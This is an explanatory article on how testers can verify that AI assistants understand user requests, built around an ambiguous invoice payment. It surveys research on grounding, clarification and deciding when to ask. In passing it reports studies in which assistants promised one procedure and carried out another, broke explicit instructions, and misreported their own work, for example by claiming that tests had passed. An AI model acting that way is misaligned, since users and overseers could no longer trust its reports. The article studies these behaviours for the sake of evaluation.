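# Verifying that AI assistants understand what users mean, and testing their behaviour in deployment

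## What it means for an assistant to understand a request

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and then generates text. People give assistants requests in ordinary language, and the assistants answer them or, increasingly, act on them, for example by searching a mailbox, editing a file or sending a payment. An assistant can complete a task without error even though it isn't the task the user wanted.

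Verifying understanding means gathering evidence that an assistant is attempting the task its user had in mind. The evidence is always indirect, because nobody can observe what a user wants. Testers have to use what the assistant asks, restates, computes and does to infer whether it understood.

Suppose the owner of a small firm types "Pay the Acme invoice" to an assistant with access to the firm's accounts. Two invoices from Acme are unpaid, one for 1,200 euros and one for 12,000. The owner means the smaller one, which arrived this morning, and has forgotten about the other.

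The words fit both invoices, so the request has two *readings*, interpretations that its words and context allow. The owner's immediate goal is for Acme to receive 1,200 euros against this morning's invoice. The owner also expects the assistant to pay only once, to use the business account rather than the payroll account, and not to pay anything the firm is disputing, but would never think to type these limits. The payment also serves a wider purpose, such as making sure Acme keeps delivering before a busy week. A user's *intent* is what the user wants the request to achieve, including the limits that the user takes for granted and leaves unsaid.

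An assistant can get one of these layers right and miss another. Paying 12,000 euros obeys the words and misses the goal. Paying 1,200 euros from the payroll account reaches the goal and breaks a limit. If Acme ships only on receipt of the money, a transfer that takes five days respects the goal and the limits and defeats the purpose. (It would be harsh to blame the assistant for that last one if nobody had told it how Acme ships.)

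*How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, similarly defines intent as the condition that a user's desire or intention places on what the system is to bring about. It also notes that people make requests at different levels of detail. "See that Acme has its money by Friday" specifies a result but not how to achieve it, while "Transfer 1,200 euros to this account number" specifies the operation. The second request leaves little room for misunderstanding, but a user who has to spell out every operation benefits little from an assistant.

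### What is said and what is meant

People usually close gaps of this sort without noticing. *Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the classic account of how they do it. It separates what a speaker says, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words, from what the speaker *implicates*, or suggests by saying it. In Grice's example, someone asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank and is told that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The remark about prison literally means only that he hasn't been there, but the speaker is suggesting something else, perhaps that he is the sort of man who would be tempted by a bank's money.

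On Grice's account, hearers work out what a speaker means from what they say by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. A cooperative speaker gives as much information as the conversation needs and no more, doesn't say things without evidence, keeps to the point and is clear. When the literal meaning would break one of these expectations, the hearer looks for a meaning that would meet it. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) notes that people who hear "Could you close the door?" usually close the door rather than answer yes. Assistants sometimes fail to make this kind of inference, as when a user proudly presents a finished birdhouse and the assistant suggests improvements. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) describes this type of failure in Gricean terms.

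In the Acme request, even what the owner *said* is incomplete without context. Grice points out that knowing English does not tell a hearer who "he" is in a sentence, or which sense of an ambiguous phrase the speaker is using. Nor does it tell an assistant which invoice "the Acme invoice" is. The owner's wording also suggests that they know of only one open invoice. A cooperative speaker who knew of two would have said which one to pay, since the request otherwise gives too little information. An assistant that mentions the other invoice will therefore probably be telling the owner something new.

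That inference can fail. A speaker can cancel an implicature, so the owner could add "I know there are two, take whichever falls due first" without contradiction. Grice's reasoning also works best under the conditions the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, where the parties are communicating to reach a shared goal and both know it. An owner who has seen one email and an assistant with access to the whole ledger may share a goal but work from different facts. For Grice, what a speaker means on a given occasion depends entirely on what that speaker intends, so neither a dictionary nor the ledger can determine what the owner meant.

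### Intent that is still forming

The owner has a particular invoice in mind, so in principle a tester could ask which one and compare the answer with the payment. Often, though, the person making a request has no such definite intention. Ram and colleagues distinguish the ways in which a request can leave a detail open, and the differences affect whether an assistant should be marked right or wrong. The owner may not care whether the money leaves at ten o'clock or at five past, in which case any reasonable choice will do. The owner may have a definite answer but have failed to express it, as with the smaller invoice. Or the owner may not have an answer yet but would form one on seeing the options, such as paying the 12,000 euros at once or in three instalments.

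When a user works out what they want during the conversation, there is no finished intent for the assistant to understand or misunderstand at the moment of the request. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models this situation formally. It represents the user's intent at each turn as a set of requirements, together with a set of possible refinements that the user has not formed but could adopt if something in the conversation brought them up. For example, a user asks for a poem about an animal. The assistant writes about a dog, and the user realises that the animal should be a pet. That requirement is now part of the intent, although the user could not have asked for it before reading the poem.

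If an assistant's output helps form the preference by which the user then judges it, the user's later approval does not prove that the assistant had understood the request. The assistant may have guessed, and the user may have come to prefer what it produced.

Users' intent can also change during a conversation. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) took tasks that are normally given in full in a single message and turned them into conversations in which a simulated user's need emerges gradually, changes, and sometimes switches direction, while keeping each task's original scoring. Models from several families that did well on the single-message versions did substantially worse on the conversational ones. A high score on fully specified tasks is therefore poor evidence of how well a model handles the messier requests people actually make. Benchmark authors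 can still write down the intended task and score against that *reference intent*, but the score is informative about real users only to the extent that they want what the benchmark specifies.

### Agreement on every tested case

Even if the tester knows what the user wants and the assistant gets it right every time, those successes don't establish that the assistant and the user share an understanding. The best-known illustration is an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out. A woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" she may always have meant *quus*, where x quus y equals x + y if both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. In that case, to mean what she has always meant, she should have answered 5. Every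 sum she has ever done fits both functions. She can't refute the sceptic by pointing to a general instruction in her mind, because the sceptic can reinterpret the instruction to fit quus. Nor can she simply appeal to what she is disposed to answer, because some numbers are too large for her to have any disposition to add them, and the sceptic can choose a function that differs from addition only for those numbers.

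A finite record of correct answers fits more than one rule. A tester needs only this premise from Kripke's sceptic, not the sceptic's conclusion that there are no facts about what anyone means by anything, which Kripke found intolerable. Kripke called the quus suggestion wild, but with software the rival rule need not be. Suppose an assistant receives 500 test requests in which two invoices match, with no invoice above 20,000 euros, and every time it asks which one to pay. The record fits the rule "ask when two invoices match", but it also fits "ask when two invoices match, unless one exceeds 20,000 euros, and then pay the older". No programmer would write the second rule, but a language model might still follow it, because whatever rules the model has come from training.

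Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, applied Kripke's argument to language models and also ran experiments. Models added almost perfectly up to the number lengths in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed beyond those lengths, though the rule for addition is the same at any length. In another experiment, the researchers gave the models a digit-by-digit rule and told them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those 90 had a correct sequence of steps. At 35 digits, its accuracy fell to 39%.

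These experiments are deliberately narrow, and the models are not the strongest now in use. Declining accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has the wrong rule, since a person who drops a carry in a 35-digit sum still knows how to add. The 24 cases out of 90 are harder to dismiss, because the sums were right but the stated procedure, at least as the model wrote it down, did not produce them. Barman and colleagues also discuss Kripke's own solution, in which a community holds its members to a rule by continually correcting them. A model tested on a benchmark has no such community, only an unchanging set of past judgments about fixed cases.

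### The assistant's own word

Asking an assistant whether it has understood a request is not a reliable test, because its answer comes from the same process as the rest of its output. An assistant can write "Understood, I'll pay the invoice for 1,200 euros" and then call the payment function with the number of a different invoice. Nothing in the way a language model works guarantees that the sentence and the action match.

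*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) documents a mismatch between what an assistant said and what it did. Told to open each file individually, without scripts, the assistant replied "Yes, I will read each file individually" and then issued one batched call for all fifty files. Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, agreed to the instruction and then took the shortcut in all ten sessions. Shin also draws much broader conclusions, including that no one reading the text alone could ever detect such a gap, and these deserve caution. The results still support the more modest conclusion that evaluators should check the record of an assistant's actions as well as its reply.

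Models' predictions about their own behaviour are hardly better evidence. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how twelve model configurations from six laboratories behaved on nine evaluations, including how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured behaviour, where 1 would be perfect tracking and 0 none. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation, 0.28, so whatever the models got right probably came from general knowledge about AI assistants rather than knowledge of themselves. On harmful behaviours, the models' estimates for themselves were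 on average 15 percentage points lower than their estimates for a generic agent.

The study tested only how well one can forecast one's own habits, which is a different task from saying what one takes a particular request to mean. Asking and restating are useful because a reply such as "You mean the one for 1,200 euros?" gives the owner an interpretation to correct, while "I understand" does not.

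### A claim that data can refute

"The assistant understands payment requests" is a poor claim to test because it covers an unlimited range of cases and people can disagree about what would count against it. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) make a related argument about mental states in general. They argue that researchers who want to know whether a model believes something, or merely treats it as good enough to act on, have to watch what it does as the stakes and context change. They would study this behaviour first and largely set aside the question of whether models have mental states. One can accept this approach without holding that models understand nothing.

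For the Acme case, a usable replacement might be that when two invoices match, the assistant pays without asking in fewer than 2% of cases. This is a *behavioural hypothesis*, a statement of how often a system does a defined thing in a defined set of situations, precise enough for data to refute. Nine payments made without asking in a hundred randomly chosen cases would be strong evidence against it. Even if the hypothesis is true, a business that sends a thousand such requests a year could see nineteen of these payments.

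The hypothesis avoids much of the difficulty of establishing intent. The tester need only accept that the assistant should ask when the invoices differ by 10,800 euros, without knowing which one the owner meant. The evidence is the order of events in the payment log and the conversation, not the assistant's own account. Because the hypothesis covers a defined set of situations, a random sample from that set supports a conclusion about the rest of it. Kripke's problem remains for situations outside the set. If the set contains no invoices above 20,000 euros, the result gives no assurance about those.

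A single claim of this kind falls well short of what people mean by understanding. An assistant that asked a question before every payment would get a perfect score but frustrate its users. Testing a second claim, for instance that the assistant rarely asks when only one invoice matches, would reveal this problem. Further claims would have to cover the payroll account, the disputed invoice and the duplicate payment. A firm can reasonably say it has verified only the claims it has tested.

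### The system that does the paying

The hypothesis gives a rate because the same request does not always produce the same behaviour. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. In ordinary use, the software around it then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities or an adjusted version of them. An early pick can change the rest of the run. With nothing else changed, the assistant may respond to the owner's request by asking a question on Monday and making a payment on Tuesday, so one good demonstration proves very little.

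The "it" in the hypothesis also needs care, because a model can't pay anyone on its own. The owner is using a *deployed system*, made up of the model, system prompt, harness, tools and safeguards. The operator, the company that offers the assistant, usually provides the *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The *harness* is the software around the model that assembles its input text, gives it tools and carries out its actions. The *tools* are functions the model can call, such as one that searches the ledger and one that makes a transfer. Safeguards may block some actions or hold them for approval.

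Any of these parts can change the outcome while the model stays the same:

- If the system prompt tells the assistant to avoid bothering users with questions, it may pay where it would otherwise have asked.
- If the ledger search returns only the newest match, the model never receives the second invoice and has no reason to ask about it.
- If the harness drops older messages to save space, it may drop the one in which the owner said that the larger invoice was in dispute.
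- If a safeguard holds every transfer above 10,000 euros for confirmation, the owner will catch the expensive mistake, even though the model made it.

Some experimental evidence supports taking the surroundings this seriously. In Shin's file-reading sessions, compliance with the instruction rose from 0% to about 75% when the experimenter removed the tools that let the model hand off the work in bulk. These results again come from one author and older models, but the direction is what one would expect. Friedman and Duede list much the same things as ways an environment can vary: the model's weights and fixed instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and the earlier conversation the model can draw on.

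A tester who sends "Pay the Acme invoice" to the bare model, with no ledger to search, will mostly learn how the model writes about invoices. To test the 2% claim, the tester needs to run the firm's own configuration with a dummy ledger and a payment tool that moves no money, and to record the model's name and the settings of every part.

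## Checking understanding in conversation

A trial with a dummy ledger can show how often an assistant pays the wrong invoice. But before a real payment, the owner needs to find out from the conversation what the assistant is about to pay. People check each other's understanding like this all day. Researchers use the term *grounding* for the process by which two parties to a conversation establish that they have understood each other.

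### How people establish that they have understood

Clark and Schaefer's *Contributing to Discourse* (1989), the classic account, divides each contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something and expects evidence that the other has understood. In the acceptance phase, the other person gives that evidence, and the first person takes it as good enough. When the owner types "Pay the Acme invoice" and presses enter, only the presentation phase is complete.

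Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in communication* that understanding can never be perfect, so people aim for a shared belief that they have understood well enough for current purposes. How much evidence of understanding they need depends on what they are doing. If the owner only wants to look at the Acme invoice, "OK" is enough, because opening the wrong one wastes only a few seconds. A transfer of 12,000 euros requires better evidence.

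Kruijff-Korbayová (2008), in *Grounding*, a set of lecture slides, lists the five kinds of evidence in Clark and Schaefer's account. A listener can repeat the words, demonstrate what they took them to mean, acknowledge them, move on to a relevant next contribution, or simply keep paying attention. The last hardly exists in a typed chat, but the assistant could give any of the others:

- "Pay the Acme invoice, got it" repeats the words.
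- "That's 1,200 euros, for the invoice that came this morning" demonstrates a reading.
- "OK" acknowledges the request.
- "Should the money go out today?" is a relevant next contribution.

Only the demonstration shows the owner which invoice the assistant has picked. The question about timing suggests that the assistant is paying attention, but it makes equal sense for both invoices. Grounding also ends in a shared belief that the parties have understood, which can be false, so the owner and the assistant can complete both phases while thinking of different invoices.

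### Readback and teach-back

Pilots and clinicians follow fixed versions of this exchange because a misunderstanding in their work can kill someone. In a *readback*, an air traffic controller gives an instruction, such as an altitude, and the pilot repeats it. The controller corrects any difference. In *teach-back*, a clinician explains something, such as how to take a medicine, and asks the patient to explain it back in their own words. If the patient gets it wrong, the clinician explains it and asks again.

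A readback checks that the listener repeats the right words. This works in aviation because standard phrases have fixed meanings, so a pilot who repeats the right altitude has almost certainly understood the instruction. But a patient can correctly repeat "two tablets a day" and still take both at breakfast when the doctor meant one in the morning and one at night. Requests to assistants are usually more like the doctor's instruction. Both procedures also depend on the person who knows the right answer listening to the reply. In the Acme case, that person is the owner.

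### Do language models ask less than people?

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) looks for these behaviours in three sets of conversation logs. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI models that users agreed to share in exchange for free access. The Bing Chat logs come from a large commercial service that also ran on OpenAI models. In MultiWOZ, one person plays the user and another plays the assistant, so it shows what people do in the assistant's position.

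The researchers sorted the acts in these conversations into three groups. *Advancing* acts, such as acknowledgements and follow-up questions, build on what the other party said. *Disambiguating* acts deal with uncertainty through a clarifying question or an *overresponse*, an answer that includes more than the user reasonably asked for. *Addressing* acts respond to a misunderstanding that has already happened. In a *repair*, the user corrects the assistant ("I meant the small one"). The user might instead rephrase the request or start a new session.

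A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled the turns. On a small sample, its labels agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own, though far from perfectly.

| Share of that party's turns | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User repairs a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases the request | 5% | 4% |
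| Assistant overresponds | 45% | 5% |

The study's best-known finding is that models started clarification a third as often as humans, in 2% of turns compared with 6%. But those humans were the models' own users, who were reacting to long answers. The people playing assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the finding doesn't show that a person in the model's place would have done so more often.

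The result for follow-up questions is stronger. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the assistants in the human conversations. Users also had to correct the models much more often, which suggests that the models should have asked more. Shaikh and colleagues warn that differences between the datasets make direct comparisons difficult. People also write differently to machines. *Mind the Gap* (Zhang and Yu, 2025) found that customers wrote less politely and grammatically to a chatbot than to human agents. Their messages were about as informative and clear, though, so curt requests alone probably don't explain the differences between the model and human conversations.

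Misunderstandings tended to cluster. In WildChat, the chance of an addressing act was 12% at the start of a conversation but 30% on a turn that followed another addressing act. Some of this clustering may reflect difficult requests, which would cause trouble on every turn.

The researchers also built a benchmark, Rifts, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. They trained a small model to predict from the request alone what the user would do next, and kept requests where it predicted correctly. An assistant scores a point by asking a clarifying question if the user went on to correct or clarify something, by asking a follow-up question if the user went on to build on the answer, and by asking neither on the remaining requests.

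Models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 23% on Rifts, below the 33% expected from guessing. They did almost perfectly where no question was needed, but took the right initiative in only about 2% of the other cases. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and some of the scoring is debatable. Rifts counts a clarifying question as the correct reply to "What causes tailbone pain?", for example, though many people would rather have an answer. The models also rarely asked questions partly because they hadn't been told to. A small Llama model's score rose to 54% when the researchers used their predictor to add a prompt telling it to ask.

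### Clarification in real use

The largest recent measurements come from coding agents, assistants that edit files and run commands in a software project. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with its own agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops). It stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13% and to get approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. The company also used Claude itself to classify the sessions.

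*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent collection of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent stopped to ask a question in only 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, which the researchers describe as surprisingly far below Anthropic's figures. Users interrupted the agent slightly more often than it asked questions, and they objected to or corrected its work after roughly 46% of prompts.

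The two studies cover different people. Developers who publish their sessions are early adopters and may write unusually precise requests, while Anthropic's data covers its whole customer base. The studies may also define asking differently. A firm that wants to know how often its own assistant asks will therefore have to measure it. A rate of 3% isn't necessarily too low, because most turns may need no question, and whether a question is worth asking depends on how much it burdens the user and what problems it could prevent.

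The problems users run into are a better guide to what questions could prevent. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected what an agent had done. (Their 20,574 sessions include an earlier batch of the SWE-chat logs, so the two studies overlap.) In 27% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and in 44% of those misreadings, the request had left out something important. For example, one agent took "pagination" to mean infinite scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages.

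Together those percentages come to about 12% of all episodes, a rough estimate of the share that a well-chosen question might have prevented. In 38% of the episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. More questions would rarely have helped there, since the developer had already said what they wanted, and some had told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The method also misses every misunderstanding that the developer didn't notice or fixed without comment, because these leave no complaint in the log.

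### The recap before execution

An assistant can also check that it has understood a request by stating what it is about to do and waiting for the user to confirm. Hromei, Borazio and colleagues trained models to do this for a simulated robot that builds with coloured blocks (*Training Multi-Modal LLMs through Dialogue Planning for HRI*, 2025). A user might say "Add some blocks above the easternmost purple column" without specifying how many blocks, what colour or how to arrange them. The model lists the missing details, asks about them one at a time, and revises the list after each answer. It then restates the whole command for the user to confirm.

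Suppose the accounts assistant has wrongly chosen the 12,000-euro invoice. If its recap says "I'll pay the Acme invoice. Shall I go ahead?", the owner will say yes, because the recap repeats their request without specifying which invoice it means. If it says "I'll pay Acme 12,000 euros. Shall I go ahead?", an owner who is thinking of a 1,200-euro invoice has a good chance of stopping the payment.

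A recap can only expose a misunderstanding if it would have been worded differently under the correct reading. The amount distinguishes these two invoices, but it doesn't show which account the money will come from. If Acme had sent two invoices for 1,200 euros each, the recap would need a date or an invoice number to distinguish them. A template that gives only the payee and the amount will therefore miss some errors. Including every detail would fix this, but the owner would have more to read before each payment and might stop reading.

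Microsoft's design guidance *Pattern 10A* recommends letting the user choose from several likely interpretations when a system is unsure which one they meant, for example "1,200 euros from this morning, or the older one for 12,000?" Microsoft warns that such dialogues interrupt people and that the options may be irrelevant or too similar. But choosing makes the user supply the answer rather than just agree with one.

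However, it only works if the assistant knows there is more than one option. If an incomplete ledger search misses the smaller invoice, a recap that includes the amount still gives the owner a chance to catch the mistake. It therefore makes sense for the assistant to recap large payments even when the request seems clear to it.

### When users approve without checking

A recap protects the owner only if the owner reads it. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Is That Clear?*, where 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or arranging a group dinner. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions. Half the participants first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences.

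Those participants felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error when it was in a part of the decision that a question had covered. The owner could make the same mistake. After telling the assistant "the one for 1,200", they may glance at "1,200 euros to Acme from the payroll account", see the number they gave and approve the payment.

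The experiment tested questions rather than recaps, so it is only indirect evidence about recaps. The participants who answered questions also received answers tailored to their preferences, which may partly explain why they accepted them so readily. The decisions were also hypothetical, so mistakes had no consequences. Still, 143 of the 180 participants had said that they always or often compare options and check details when working with AI, so users saying that they read confirmations is weak evidence that they do. A firm could measure whether its staff read them by running a trial with dummy payments, including a few wrong recaps, and counting how many of those the staff approve.

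Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work. Watching is reasonable for code, which a developer can usually revert, but much less suitable for payments, because the money may be gone before the user interrupts.

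### When the action differs from the recap

A careful owner can approve the right recap and still end up with the wrong payment. Shin's file-reading sessions showed an assistant promising one thing and doing another. Tang and colleagues found that agents misreported their own work in 23% of episodes, for example by claiming that a test or an upload had succeeded when it hadn't. Those reports were mostly about past work, whereas a recap describes what comes next, but in both cases the user relies on the model's description of an action instead of the action itself.

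For payments, the harness can close most of this gap. The model first prepares the payment call, with its payee, amount, invoice number and account. The harness holds the call and builds the confirmation message from those values, without asking the model to describe them. If the owner says yes, the harness releases exactly that call. If the model changes any value, the harness asks again. The message can still mislead if the ledger is wrong, for example because someone entered the invoice under the wrong number.

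If the model writes the recap itself, a tester should compare each detail in it with the payment log, over many runs. The tester should also check everything else the assistant did after the owner agreed, including any payment missing from the recap. Otherwise, an assistant that pays the agreed 1,200 euros and then also pays the 12,000-euro invoice would pass the test, because it did everything in its recap.

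## Deciding when to ask and when to act

Questions and recaps make mistakes less likely but take up the owner's time, so the assistant needs a way to decide when they are worth that time.

### The value of a question

The usual approach compares expected losses, meaning losses averaged over the possibilities and weighted by their probabilities. The assistant should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c* + *r*

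Here *p* is the probability that the most likely reading is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on that reading if it is wrong, *c* is the loss from asking the question, and *r* is the expected loss that remains after the user answers.

Suppose the assistant thinks the owner probably means the 12,000-euro invoice, because it is overdue, but sees a 15% chance that the owner means the one for 1,200. Let one unit of harm be the nuisance of answering one question, and suppose that paying the wrong invoice is as bad as answering 40 questions. If the answer settles the matter, *r* is zero. Acting then causes 0.15 × 40 = 6 units of harm on average and asking causes 1, so the assistant should ask. The two options are equally good when the chance of paying the wrong invoice is 1/40, or 2.5%.

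If the owner picks the wrong option in 2% of answers, *r* is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8. The expected loss from asking is then 1.8 units, and the break-even probability rises to 4.5%.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, give a more general formula for what a question is worth before subtracting its cost:

value = E<sub>answer</sub>[ max<sub>action</sub> E(utility | answer) ] − max<sub>action</sub> E(utility)

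The first term is how well the assistant can expect to do if it hears an answer and then takes the best action. The second is how well it can do by taking the best action now.

That best action does not have to match the most likely reading. Suppose that wrongly paying the 1,200 euros causes a loss of only 5 units, because the assistant can still pay the 12,000 the next day. Paying the smaller invoice now has an expected loss of 0.85 × 5 = 4.25 units, which is less than the 6 units for paying the larger, more likely one. The question is therefore worth 4.25 units, still well above the loss from asking it. With these losses, the assistant should ask whenever the chance that the owner means the smaller invoice is between 2.5% and 80%. Above 80%, it should pay the smaller one without asking.

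### Reversible payments

Now suppose the bank holds each transfer for an hour, and cancelling one takes the owner 2 units of effort. If the owner notices every wrong payment in time, acting takes only 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 units of the owner's effort on average. The assistant should then pay and tell the owner what it did. The break-even probability rises to 50%.

But the owner may not notice a wrong payment in time to cancel it. If they catch 80% of wrong payments, the average wrong payment costs 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 40 = 9.6 units. At a 15% chance of error, acting then costs an average of 0.15 × 9.6 = 1.44 units, so the assistant should ask after all. The cancel button would justify acting without asking only if the owner caught more than about 88% of wrong payments. Expecting that may be optimistic, given how readily people in the experiment on everyday decisions accepted faulty answers.

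### Estimating the probabilities

The 15% in this example is invented. In practice, the assistant has to estimate this figure, and one way is to have the language model generate several guesses about what the user meant.

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes a method of this kind, INTENT-SIM. The model writes a clarifying question and answers it ten times as the user. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing, and each group's share of the ten serves as the probability of that meaning. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the simulated answers meant awards won and 20% meant nominations.

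INTENT-SIM then computes the *entropy* of the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely readings have an entropy of 1 bit, an 85–15 split has 0.61, and a single certain reading has 0. Entropy can rank requests by how unclear they are, but it does not reflect the stakes. An 85–15 split between two ten-euro invoices has the same entropy as one between 1,200 and 12,000 euros.

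Ten samples are also too few when mistakes are serious. A reading needs only a 2.5% chance of being right to justify a question about Acme, but even one with a 5% chance would be missing from all ten samples about 60% of the time.

Zhang and Choi tested INTENT-SIM on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In four of six combinations of task and model, it was the best of four methods at finding requests that clarification would help, though often only slightly better than chance. On question answering with GPT-3, asking about the 30% of questions with the highest entropy produced 49% of the improvement available from asking about all of them. A simpler method that sampled the model's answers did equally well there. The tests used GPT-3 and LLaMA-2, which are now several generations old.

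An option that takes fewer resources is to have the model rate its uncertainty as a number. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompted agents to rate how incomplete the request was from 0 to 1 before choosing each action, and to ask the user if the rating reached 0.5. He tested five models on shopping and household tasks after removing details from half the instructions, for example by changing a household goal to "put a mug somewhere".

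He scored the agents with F1, which combines the share of their questions that were needed with the share of needed questions they asked. On the household tasks, the rating raised F1 by 73% over a baseline in which agents stated only their confidence in each action. The absolute scores are less impressive, averaging 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks, while an agent that always asked would score about 0.67 on both. The household result is still useful, because the agents chose correctly between asking and acting about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for always asking, but on the shopping tasks they did no better than chance.

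Extra self-assessment also seemed to distract the agents slightly. Average task success fell from 28.6% with the baseline to 27.0% with the rating.

Models also tend to overstate their confidence. GPT-5.1's confidence in its actions exceeded its success rate on every benchmark, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points depending on the benchmark and method. If a model is similarly overconfident about what a request means, it may report a 2% chance that it has the wrong invoice when the real chance is 15%, and pay it. A firm can check for this by collecting requests on which the assistant reported a 2% chance of error, asking the people who made them what they meant, and counting how often the assistant misread them.

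### Which doubt a question can resolve

A single confidence figure also doesn't show why the assistant is unsure. The assistant may not be sure which invoice the owner means. It may know that but not whether Acme's bank details are current. Or it may know both and be unsure that it can complete the bank's payment form correctly.

Only doubt about which invoice the owner meant is a reason to ask them. If the bank details may be outdated, the assistant should check the supplier record or contact Acme, and if it can't handle the form, it should hand the job to someone who can. Asking "Which invoice?" when the problem is an outdated account number interrupts the owner without reducing the expected loss.

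Zhang and Choi required their methods to find answers that were wrong and that clarification would correct, which is harder than spotting probable errors. A model that has never learned a fact will answer a question about it wrongly, however clearly the user phrases it. Matsnev makes a similar argument for agents. An agent may have low confidence just because a clear task is difficult, and it may be highly confident in its next step after silently picking one reading of a vague request.

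### When one action suits every reading

An assistant that is unsure what the user meant doesn't always need to ask. Suppose Acme sent the 1,200-euro invoice and then sent it again as a reminder, with the same invoice number. The owner could mean either document, and the entropy over the two readings could be at its maximum. But the correct payment is the same either way, so asking has no value.

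Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, build a test around this point, which they call *actionable indeterminacy*. For each reading consistent with what the user has said, they list the acceptable actions. If at least one action is on every list, the assistant should take it. If every reading is feasible but no action is on every list, it should ask. If the request is impossible to satisfy as it stands, the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change that makes it possible.

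The last case would arise if the owner asked the assistant to pay the 12,000 euros today from an account holding 9,000. Asking what the owner meant wouldn't help, but the assistant could propose paying on Friday instead.

In one worked example, four people have each ranked four apartments and must choose one together. Unless the table indicates otherwise, the best apartment is the one whose worst ranking from any of the four people is highest.

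| The request | Best apartment | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Omits whether the first resident prefers apartment 1 or 3 | 1 either way | Act |
| Omits whether the first resident prefers apartment 1 or 2 | 1 or 2, depending on the answer | Ask |
| Allows two rules: best total ranking, or most first choices | 4 under both | Act |
| Also allows the rule about the lowest ranking | 4 or 1, depending on the rule | Ask |
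| Limits rent to 10,000 and the commute to 18 minutes | 3 | Act |
| Limits rent to 7,000 and the commute to 18 minutes | None | Propose a higher rent or a longer commute |

The first two requests each omit one comparison by the same resident. An assistant that asks whenever information is missing will get one right and the other wrong.

On 4,320 tasks of this kind, GPT-6 Astra chose the correct type of response 93% of the time. The tasks came in groups of six, and it got all six right in 65% of groups. Of its 321 errors, 303 came on tasks where it should simply have acted, as did 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551 errors. Both models almost always stepped in when they needed to, but they sometimes also stepped in when they didn't need to.

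The way the prompt asked for a response affected accuracy. In a comparison on half of these tasks, Astra's accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% when the prompt spelled out what each type of response had to contain. It reached 97.6% when the prompt also asked for supporting evidence, such as the best action under each reading. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved too. An accounts assistant could use this approach by writing down the payment it would make under each reading before deciding whether to ask.

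These puzzles have complete lists of options, and Li and colleagues supply the facts that determine which readings are admissible. An accounts assistant has to find the readings itself, and may never discover the second invoice. The rule also ignores probabilities, so it requires a question even if there is only a 1% chance that the owner means the smaller invoice, as long as that reading is admissible. Comparing expected losses favours paying, since the expected loss from paying is only 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 units. Someone therefore has to decide how unlikely a reading must be before the assistant can ignore it, and that decision depends on the stakes.

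### Training a model to ask

Prompting can improve these decisions, but developers can also train a model to make them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the behaviour that earned higher rewards more likely. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a method that uses this approach with separate rewards for the final answer, when the model asks and how it asks.

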